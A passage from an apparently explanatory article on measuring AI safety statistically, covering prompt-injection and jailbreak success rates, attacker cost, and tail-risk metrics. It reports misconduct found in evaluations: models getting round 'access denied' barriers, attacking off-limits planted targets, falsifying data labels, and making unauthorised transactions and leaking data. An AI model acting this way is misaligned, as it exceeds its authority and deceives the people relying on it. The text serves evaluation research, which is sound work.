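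Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 shows how far real results can fall below the bound. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives its results on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong prompt injections:

| Attempts | Measured success | Formula applied to the 4.7% average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The bound is close at ten attempts but much too high at 100, which suggests that some targets were far harder to break than others. A developer could not have known this from the first row alone.

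Testing each prompt separately introduces the opposite error if the number of attempts is small. A prompt that never fails in 100 attempts gets an estimated failure probability of zero, so the formula gives zero risk for any number of attempts. If the true probability is 0.5%, an attacker with 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed.

Feng, Liu and colleagues measured the size of this error in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). They made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful prompts and tried to predict the success rate after 1,000, using three attack methods, two older models and two judges. Applying the formula to each prompt's observed rate was off by 12 percentage points on average, and never too high. The researchers' own method first estimates how the success probabilities vary across prompts, and then uses this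 approximation:

1 − A(N) ≈ (1 − A(n)) · (n/N)^α

Here A(n) is the measured success rate after n attempts, N is the larger number of attempts, and α describes the spread of the probabilities near zero. A small α means that nearly every attempt fails on many prompts, so the share of unbroken prompts shrinks slowly. This method had an average error of 1.7 points. The Opus 4.5 results at 10 and 100 attempts give an α of about 0.25, which would mean a success rate of roughly 79% after 1,000 attempts. This is a rough guess, because two measurements are too few to check whether the approximation suits that model.

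The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on the first try but more successful by the fifteenth. A report should therefore give success rates for several numbers of attempts, including one that a determined attacker could realistically make.

### Why adaptive attackers escape the bound

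The upper bound assumes that every attempt at a prompt has the same chance of success and that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. A person who reads the model's refusals and changes approach violates both assumptions. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and what the attacker learns from each failure doubles the chance for the next attempt. The attacker then has a 51% chance of succeeding within six attempts, whereas the bound calculated from the initial 1% rate is 6%.

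An attacker with a varied collection of attacks can exceed the bound without learning anything. Suppose a tester has 15 attacks, one of which always works while the other 14 never do. The average success rate is 6.7%, so the formula gives 64% for 15 attempts, but an attacker who tries each attack once will always succeed. In general, the success rate over k attempts can be as high as k times the average rate of the attempts made, and nobody knows that average in advance for an adaptive attacker.

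Dependence between attempts can also help the defender. A company can suspend an account after repeated suspicious requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more dual-use requests from users its systems have flagged as high-risk. Later attempts are then less likely to succeed than the first. A test that starts each attempt from a new, unflagged account will not measure this protection, although an attacker may also be able to open new accounts.

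OpenAI's tests with adaptive attackers measure this kind of resistance directly. An attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. This is the any-of-k measure, except that it counts the model's successes instead of the attacker's. It doesn't rely on the formula or assume that attempts are independent, but it covers only the attackers that OpenAI built.

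### GPT-6 Astra and the Gray Swan tracker

OpenAI published two results on prompt injection for GPT-6 Astra that look very different. In an internal test with malicious instructions in third-party content, average robustness per query rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. In the Gray Swan test mentioned earlier, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

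The number of attempts explains only part of the difference between 0.21% and 8.5%. For at least one of 15 attempts to succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time on the Gray Swan benchmark, the average attempt must have succeeded at least 8.5% / 15, or 0.57%, of the time. That is nearly three times the internal failure rate, so the tests must also differ in difficulty. The internal test used GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, and Astra may have become especially good at resisting its style of attack. Gray Swan selected its attacks from competitions held in early 2026, and the attacks covered coding, computer use and other tools.

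The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative because both models faced the same benchmark with the same number of attempts. Attackers succeeded less than a third as often against Astra as against Sol. OpenAI says the tested version of Astra had safeguards enabled but doesn't say whether Sol did, so some of the improvement could come from the system around the model.

In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which runs the same tests on models from different companies. iAfrica, drawing on a TechCrunch report, gives the results for prompt injection within 15 attacks, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

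| Model | Compromised within 15 attacks |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% |

Anthropic's models came close behind Google's. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* specifies that the 15 attacks differed from each other, so the any-of-k formula cannot turn these figures into exact rates per attack. The figures do show that the average rate for a single attack must lie between 0.15% and 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, and between 6.3% and 94.3% for Nemotron. These ranges do not overlap, so Nemotron's average rate must be worse than Argon's.

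GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% can't safely be compared with the figures in this table. Both come from Gray Swan and use 15 attempts, but the tracker may use newer attacks or different safeguards. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, though Nvidia's model had the worst injection result.

### What cost adds to a rate

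Success rates stop distinguishing between models when attackers have enough time to break all of them. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute eventually broke every system it tested, but the time this took varied widely. Over six months, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. In one comparison, a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A 100% success rate doesn't show these differences, which matter because a longer attack deters casual users and gives the company more time to notice.

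FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues describe the method in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They wrote 360 harmful goals, split equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They then randomly combined 67 known building blocks into 1,000 attacks, and had an experienced tester assemble another 500. To save money, they tried each attack on a few goals first and ran only the promising attacks on the full set. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the goals in at least one of the five areas.

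| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, calculated by assuming that one exists among attacks of this kind. Finding none in 1,000 random attacks is compatible with a true rate of about three in 1,000. The actual cost could be far higher than $14,000, or no such jailbreak might exist.

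FAR.AI's launch page, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), cautions that the dollar figures measure how hard it is to find an attack with the organisation's own tools. They exclude the cost of building similar tools, which an outsider would have to do first. But expertise makes the search much cheaper. About one in 16 random attacks was universal against Grok 4.5, compared with three in four of the expert's attacks. An attacker can also reuse a universal jailbreak for many harmful requests until the developer blocks the method, so the attacker pays the search cost only once.

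The judge undercounted successful attacks. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, it missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed ones. With those error rates, an attack that worked on 90% of goals would score only about 69%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The judge missed 33% of successful attacks in biology, so an attack that worked on every biology goal would, on average, still fall short of that threshold. Blatantly harmful answers may be easier to recognise, and the judge did find ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The judge's miss rate on answers from Claude and GPT models is uncertain because the human check included few successful attacks on them.

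Timm and colleagues used the companies' public APIs, where the companies' own safeguards could intervene. OpenAI's jailbreak tests leave out its production safeguards, so the two sets of results for GPT-5.6 Sol measure different things. Timm and colleagues also note that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer. They ran most models at or near their highest reasoning setting, but screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that did best, at a medium one. If anything, the lower setting made the test harder for those two models.

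*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures an attacker's effort in computation instead of dollars. It plots the chance of success against the total number of calculations used, so very different attack methods can be compared on one chart. Larger models were much better at resisting attacks that used a lot of computation, but little better at resisting those that used less. Within a single model, the computation needed for an attack varied by up to about five times between categories of harm. FAR.AI found similar unevenness in Grok 4.5, where finding a universal jailbreak for cyber threats alone cost only $24. A report should therefore give the effort needed for each category, because an average can hide how easy it is to attack a particular one.

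### How a fixed attack set goes stale

Developers study published attacks and train their models to resist them. A fixed set of attacks therefore becomes easier to resist over time, even if new attacks succeed as often as before. OpenAI has retired two older prompt injection tests because recent models had come close to the maximum score. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.99% on a third test, which measures whether users can override higher-priority instructions, so that test can no longer show much improvement either.

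A model can score almost perfectly on old attacks and still have serious weaknesses. In spring 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute invited the public to attack 22 models in a month-long challenge. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, an average of about 3.4%, but Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that attackers eventually broke every agent. Zou argues that benchmarks with fixed attacks create a false sense of security. FAR.AI's leaderboard currently has the same limitation because it excludes methods that refine an attack by repeatedly querying the target.

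A test set of attacks stays useful for longer if the attacks beat the strongest available models. NIST, the US standards agency, analyzed a red-teaming competition and found that attacks which beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. So a set collected from weak models may be too easy for a strong one from the start.

A developer can keep an old set of attacks to check that past weaknesses have not returned, and add new attacks for each release. Dziemian and colleagues plan quarterly updates to their benchmark for this reason. Some of the new attacks should come from people or models that had no part in the training. The developer also has to run the previous model on the new set, because only results on the same attacks can show which model is safer. If 5% of last year's attacks succeeded against the old model and 8% of this year's succeed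 against the new one, the new model may still be safer.

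## How an average hides rare failures, and what to report beside it

The violation, refusal and attack success rates described so far are all averages, and two models with the same average can fail in very different ways. An average can hide a cluster of failures in one category of prompt, or the fact that a model answers the same prompt safely one day and harmfully the next. It may also give a trivial failure the same weight as a disastrous one, and it leaves out how many people use the model. For each of these problems, another number should be reported beside the average.

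### Failures that cluster in one category

Imagine a test with 1,000 prompts from each of ten categories, on which two models each fail 50 times in 10,000.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm prompts | 5 failures (0.5%) | 41 failures (4.1%) |
| Each of the other nine categories | 5 failures (0.5%) | 1 failure (0.1%) |
| All prompts | 50 failures (0.5%) | 50 failures (0.5%) |

Model B is eight times as likely as model A to fail someone who asks about self-harm. Weighting the prompts to match real use can hide this difference even more. If only 1% of real prompts concern self-harm, model B's overall failure rate falls to 0.14% (0.01 × 4.1% + 0.99 × 0.1%) while model A's stays at 0.5%, which makes model B look more than three times as safe.

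The report should therefore give the rate for the worst category, with its confidence interval. The Wilson interval suits rates near zero better than the simple formula used for win rates. For self-harm answers, it runs from 3.0% to 5.5% for model B and from 0.2% to 1.2% for model A.

Choosing the worst category after seeing the results exaggerates how bad it is. If a model's true rate were 0.5% in all ten categories, the highest measured rate would average nearly 0.9% by chance alone. A developer can correct for this by testing the worst category again on new prompts, or by using a wider confidence interval. With ten categories, using a 99.5% interval for each keeps the chance that any of them misses its true rate to about 5%. Model B's interval then widens to 2.7% to 6.2%, and the problem is still clear.

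Real results vary between categories at least as much as in this example. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average safety score of 73.2% across 20 models and ten risk areas, but the individual scores range from 8.7% to 100%. Twelve of the models scored 100% in at least one area.

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 2,046 messages that suggested a mental-health crisis. The researchers sorted the messages into six categories, such as suicidal thoughts and anxiety attacks, and had a model judge rate each answer from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers less than 1% of the time in every category except self-harm, where the rate was 1.92%. Grok 4 Fast gave harmful answers to 17.51% of the self-harm messages. An average over all six categories would make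 both models look safer than they are for people who injure themselves.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra are a good example of reporting by category. OpenAI gave models office tasks in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management software. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions confusing, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask for the user's approval. The table shows how often the two main models caused each kind of harm.

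| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration (leaking data) | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Weakening security | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
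| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without the policy, Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions was twice its overall rate. The policy, which users get by default, cut unauthorised transactions by more than a third but did not reduce data leaks, which became the worst category. Readers can't see either fact from the overall rates, which were 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it. OpenAI's table has no confidence intervals, so the rise in leaks from 4.3% to 4.5% may be chance. The rates also don't predict how often these failures happen in ordinary offices, because OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes.

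The category with the highest failure rate is not always the most harmful one. Another OpenAI test measures how often a model tries to get round a barrier it should respect, such as an "access denied" message. Astra did so in 19% of cases, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That 19% is far higher than any rate in Astra's office results, but OpenAI notes that the test mostly covers low-stakes situations. An unauthorised payment could easily do more damage. A report should name both the category with the highest failure rate and the one with the most harmful failures.

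### One answer per prompt

A language model generates text partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and comply the next time. The per-prompt failure probability is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to a given prompt is a failure. Most tests collect one answer to each prompt, which is enough to estimate the average of these probabilities but not how they vary from prompt to prompt. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) points out the same problem with average scores on multiple-choice tests.

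Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how many failures a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. They gave five models 313 plainly harmful requests, such as one for help with a deceptive email to obtain banking details, and used no jailbreaks. Each model answered every request once, and then 10,000 times. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

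| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models' safety ranking also changed with the number of answers per request. At first, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to no more requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after about 1,000 answers per request, it had given them to more. Phi-4 looked only slightly safer than either model on the first answer, but much safer after 10,000.

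A request with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer on each try has a 63% chance of counting as a failure after 10,000 tries, so the 74.0% in the right-hand column does not mean that Llama-3.1-8B is usually dangerous. Part of the increase between the columns may also come from a change in sampling method. For the single answer, the models always chose the most likely next word, while the 10,000 answers used ordinary random sampling.

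Even a low error rate in the judge matters over so many answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if every answer were harmless. The low result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge was usually more accurate, but its error rate may differ between models. As with other rare violations, people should review the flagged answers.

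Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, found similar effects with far fewer answers. Four models answered about 225 risky prompts three times each, and then up to 100 times. Models that scored similarly after three answers had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two after many more answers, and some changed places in the ranking. In the three-answer test, 81.7% of model-prompt pairs had no failures. Some of those prompts later produced occasional failures, even at the lowest randomness setting.

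Broadwater concludes that small samples underestimate the risk. That is true of the share of prompts that ever fail, which can only rise as answers accumulate, but one answer per prompt estimates the average failure rate without bias. For developers who want only that average, adding prompts is more useful than repeating them. Repeated answers are useful when the developer needs to know whether a few prompts fail often or many fail occasionally.

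A simple way to report this is to give the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a few fixed levels, such as 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The three imaginary models in the previous section all failed 1% of the time on average. Two of them had no prompts above the 10% level, but the model whose failures were completely predictable had 1% of prompts above it.

The lowest levels are expensive to check. Even if 100 answers to a prompt are all safe, its failure probability could still be about 3%, and collecting 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts means judging 100,000 answers. To save money, a developer can sample each prompt a few times, then collect more answers to the prompts that produced failures. The developer should estimate the failure rates of those prompts from the new answers only, because choosing prompts for their failures makes their original failure rates too high.

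The probability of failure also depends on a prompt's exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to disguise their purpose. Qwen2.5-7B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was 0.02%, but it rose to 45% with the worst rewording, which asked how such beliefs could spread most powerfully. Choosing the worst of 25 versions gives an extreme result, but real users will also phrase the same question in many ways. Testers should sample several wordings of each important request instead of repeating one wording thousands of times.

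### Worst-of-k scores

Many answers are neither safe nor unsafe but somewhere in between, such as medical advice that leaves out a warning. For these, a tester can report a worst-of-k score. This is the score of the worst of k answers to the same prompt, averaged over all the prompts. If a tester has n scored answers, sorted from worst to best as s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ, the expected worst score among k of them is:

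worst-of-k = Σ sᵢ · C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula averages over every group of k answers, so the result does not depend on which group the tester picks.

Suppose one model gives ten answers that all score 0.82, and another gives nine that score 0.9 and one that scores 0.1. Both models average 0.82.

| | Always 0.82 | Nine good answers, one bad |
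|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Worst of 3 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Worst of 5 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Worst of 10 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

HealthBench, a public test of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI developed with 262 doctors, uses this measure under the name "worst-at-k". According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), worst-case performance was a third lower than average. However, OpenAI's HealthBench table for GPT-6 Astra has only average scores. On the version for professionals, Astra scored 64.7 after an adjustment for length, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the table doesn't show whether Astra's worst answers also improved.

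*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) applied the measure to 60 clinical cases, with ten answers from each model to each case. At k = 10, the score of MedGPT, a specialised medical model, fell by about a third. The scores of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B fell by about two thirds, and Claude 3.7's ended below 0.1. Some of these drops may come from scoring errors, because taking the lowest of ten scores also selects answers that the judge wrongly marked down.

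Worst-of-k scores are comparable only when k is the same, since a larger k gives a lower score for any model whose answers vary. A reasonable choice of k is the number of times people are likely to ask the same question. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) instead reports the gap between a model's 90th- and 10th-percentile scores over repeated runs, which doesn't require choosing k. The gap helps distinguish a model that has become worse from one that has become less consistent. But the 10th percentile doesn't measure how bad the worst tenth of answers are, so it can miss a terrible answer that appears once in 20 tries.

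### Failures of different severity

A violation rate counts every failure equally, however much harm it does. If the developer instead gives each answer a harm score, with zero for harmless answers, it can calculate the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. CVaR is the average harm across a stated fraction of cases with the highest harm scores, such as the worst 1%. For 1,000 answers, the worst-1% CVaR is the average score of the ten most harmful answers.

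If the cutoff falls within a group of equally harmful answers, only part of the group counts. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, restated here in terms of harm. If 4% of answers have a harm of 1, another 8% have a harm of 0.5 and the rest have none, the worst 10% consists of all the 4% and three quarters of the 8%. Its average harm is (0.04 × 1 + 0.06 × 0.5) / 0.10 = 0.7.

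The chosen fraction can decide whether CVaR shows any difference between two models. In the next example, each model gives 1,000 answers.

| | Model C: 50 harms of size 1 | Model D: 5 harms of size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 1 | 5 |
| Average of the worst 0.5% | 1 | 10 |

The worst-5% averages are equal because each model's worst 50 answers include all of its harm. Bourigault and colleagues prove that whenever harmful cases are rarer than the chosen fraction q, CVaR equals the mean harm divided by q. For a model that fails in 0.1% of cases, the worst-1% average is therefore 100 times the mean and adds no information beyond it.

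A developer who chose the CVaR level after seeing the results could present models C and D as equally risky or as very different. Developers therefore have to fix the levels before the test, and at least one should be smaller than the expected failure rate. There is no accepted rule for choosing a level. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), which trains a model to adapt to different CVaR levels, offers no rule for particular uses and suggests that researchers might estimate a suitable level from people's choices. Until such estimates exist, developers can report two or three levels, such as the worst 5%, 1% and 0.1%.

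CVaR also requires harm scores that make sense to add. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates severity from 1 to 7, with death and irreversible harm at the top. This scale ranks harms, but averaging the ratings would treat one death as equal to seven of the mildest harms. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) instead gives medical errors explicit weights of 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. People will disagree about these weights, but they can see them and recalculate the result with their own.

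Developers who can't agree on weights can report the share of answers at or above a stated severity. Wu and colleagues also did this, using 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice, and variants of those cases. Following a model's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as not recommending an urgent test, which a safety test that checks only for dangerous statements would miss. Doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases, and a medical model that refuses every request would presumably do about as badly.

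A severe-failure rate depends on the cutoff the developer chooses and how the developer processes the scores. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compares ten models with the doctors on a hospital ward, using scores from 1 to 5. When a score of 2 or lower counted as a severe risk, the best six models had rates of up to 11%, about half the ward's. The researchers then calibrated the scores against an expert panel with isotonic regression, the averaging method described earlier, and raised the cutoff to 2.5. After these changes, the rates for all ten models and the ward fell below 3%.

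One likely reason for the fall is that a calibrated score predicts the average rating of similar answers, and averages are less extreme than individual ratings. If half the answers with a raw score of 2 deserve a 1 and the other half a 4, calibration gives all of them 2.5, which hides the dangerous ones. Calibrated scores are good for estimating a mean, but a tail measure needs individual ratings, preferably human ones for the worst answers.

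### What the SHARP study found

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) is one of the more detailed comparisons of CVaR with the mean. Eleven models answered 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three model judges scored each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information, with the name of the model that wrote it hidden. The researchers combined these scores on a logarithmic scale that rises steeply for the worst answers, and used the average of the worst 5%, or about 45 prompts per model, as their main result. The table shows six of the models, with 95% intervals in brackets. Lower scores are better.

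| Model | Mean harm score | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 (0.13–0.19) | 1.69 (1.31–2.00) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 (0.39–0.52) | 3.78 (3.30–4.25) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 (0.40–0.52) | 3.50 (3.15–3.83) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.21 (1.11–1.31) | 5.29 (4.95–5.61) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.30 (1.19–1.41) | 5.73 (5.11–6.49) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 (2.00–2.31) | 8.40 (6.89–10.17) |

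Abhishek and colleagues conclude that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their worst cases, but their own figures do not support this. Among the eleven models, any two with means within 10% of each other have worst-5% averages that differ by at most 13%. The rankings by mean and by CVaR are the same except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro change places, and their intervals overlap.

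GPT-OSS-120B ranks seventh and DeepSeek-Chat eighth on both the overall average and the worst-5% average, so a buyer would make the same choice with either measure. The difference between their worst-5% averages is also not statistically significant. The paper nevertheless uses these two models as an example of a decision that would change if a buyer looked at the tail.

The study is more useful for finding what a model's worst answers have in common. Bias accounted for 44% of the worst-5% score for Llama 3.3 70B, while unreliable information was the largest part for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 33%. The two models' developers would need to fix different problems. The results are limited because each model answered each prompt only once and a refusal counted as low harm.

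SHARP therefore does not show that averages usually mislead. Models that are worse on average often have worse extremes too, and then the two measures agree. But the measures can disagree, as they do for the imaginary models C and D, and a developer can't know whether they agree without calculating both.

### Rates without volume

A report should also give the number of uses beside the failure rate. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and fails once in a million. On average, it would fail once a day. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or 63%, and about 26% of days would have two or more.

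| Queries a day | Expected failures a day | Chance of at least one that day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Practically 100% |

The same model might be acceptable for a small company, which would see a failure about once every 100 days, and unacceptable for a service with a billion queries a day. OpenAI's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns may look low, but it would mean 86 violations a day for a service with a million turns a day.

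Growth in use can also outweigh an improvement in the model. If a new version halves the failure rate but three times as many people use it, the number of failures rises by half. The developer can fairly call the model safer even though the public experiences more harm. A report should state the expected number of failures per day or week at the planned scale, separately for each level of severity, and recalculate it when use grows.

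This calculation needs rates from representative prompts, so it cannot use Astra's results on the office tasks. Calculating the chance of at least one failure also requires assuming that failures are independent. If a faulty search result causes hundreds of failures in one afternoon, the expected number over a year could be unchanged, but there would be more days with few or no failures and a few days with very many, which a company needs to prepare for when planning its emergency response.

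### The case for averages

The average is still useful for estimating total harm. If harms can be added together, and a developer measures their severity on a representative sample of real use, the mean harm multiplied by the number of uses is the total expected harm. Models C and D both have a mean of 0.05, so each would cause about 50,000 units of harm in a million uses. Someone who wants to minimise total harm has no reason to prefer one over the other.

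Concentrating on the tail can lead to a worse choice. Suppose one model causes 200 harms of size 1 in 1,000 answers, and another causes 5 of size 20. The average harm in the worst 1% of answers is 1 for the first model and 10 for the second, so the first looks better by CVaR. But the first model causes twice as much harm in total, 200 units instead of 100. If the harms are wasted minutes or small sums of money, most people would prefer the second.

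Tail statistics are usually noisier because they depend on fewer answers. In the SHARP results for Llama 3.1 405B, the interval extends about 7% either side of the mean, but about 20% either side of the worst-5% average. A small test may therefore be able to rank two models by their means but not by their tails. Bourigault and colleagues point out that estimating a tail average accurately can require many expensive runs.

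The mean loses this advantage when a few severe cases cause most of the harm. Model D's five harms in 1,000 answers could have been one or ten by chance, so a repeat of the test might give a mean anywhere from 0.01 to 0.10. The worst-1% average would vary in proportion, from 1 to 10. The mean is then as noisy as the worst-1% average, and the noise is harder to notice because the report contains a single small number.

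Averaging harms also assumes that they can be added together, which is hard to justify when a harm is irreversible. A company can refund a thousand wrong charges but can't compensate a person who has died. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that a mean is a poor summary when a few cases could be vastly worse than the rest, and that the evidence for safety should be stricter when the possible harm is more severe and less reversible. He points to commercial aviation, which designs for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but only as an analogy, because AI developers lack aviation's long accident records and well-understood types of failure.

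A developer could account for irreversible harms in an average by giving them a very large score. This works in principle, but the mean then depends mostly on the chosen score and on events that rarely appear in the test. Small changes in either could reverse the ranking of two models. Reporting irreversible harms separately, with their own limit, makes the developer's choice easier to see and dispute.

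The total can also mislead when a few people suffer most of the harm. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a model 100 questions, and it fails on 1% of the 100,000 answers. Each person might get one bad answer, which wouldn't bother most of them. Or ten people might get nothing but bad answers, perhaps because they write in a language the model handles badly, or because they talk to it every night about harming themselves. The average is 1% in both cases, so to tell them apart, a developer can add up the harm for each user and then look at the users with the highest totals, if its privacy rules allow it to link a user's conversations. Otherwise, it can compare groups of prompts likely to come from the same kinds of user.

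Averages and tail statistics both miss severe cases that the test does not contain. If one use in a million causes a harm of size 100,000, this adds 0.1 to the true mean, twice the measured mean of model C or D. A test with 1,000 answers has only a 0.1% chance of including such a case, so the measured mean and CVaR would almost certainly leave it out. Navaie notes that no finite set of tests can cover everything people might ask a general-purpose model to do.

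OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted easier, off-limits targets in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted substantial attacks on the planted targets in 55.4% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit on its authority, because the test covered only two planted services in one unusual kind of task.

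## How to estimate failures too rare to see in a test

A test that finds no failures shows only that the failure rate is probably below some limit, which is often too high to be reassuring. Few developers can run a test large enough to see very rare failures directly. They can estimate how common these failures are with less testing, but every method for doing so relies on an assumption they can't fully check from the test results.

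### What zero failures show

Suppose a model fails on a random trial with probability p. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, because a model with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

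p ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Zero failures in 3,000 trials are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.1%, and supporting a claim that a model fails less than once in a million trials requires about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would then require about 4.7 million trials.

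*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which reserves half of the 5% for errors in each direction. With no failures, its upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. Either version is fine, but readers comparing two reports should check that both used the same one.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, evaluated GPT-6 Astra on a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. A test with 100 runs would have missed this behaviour 84% of the time. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. By the rule of three, its true rate under those instructions could still be as high as one in 6,700.

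The limit applies only to whatever the trials sampled. If a developer collects 3,000 answers to one prompt, the limit doesn't apply to other prompts. If the developer asks 100 prompts 30 times each, and failures are concentrated on a few prompts, the test may be only slightly more informative than 100 trials. A judge that catches only a share s of failures raises the limit to 3/(s · n), so missing half of them doubles it. People also need to review any flagged answers, as in the tests for policy violations, because most of them may be false alarms.

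Testers who attack a model search for failures, which is more efficient than waiting for them to occur. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure is different from estimating its probability. A successful search shows that a failure is possible, but users may never type the prompt that caused it.

### Importance sampling

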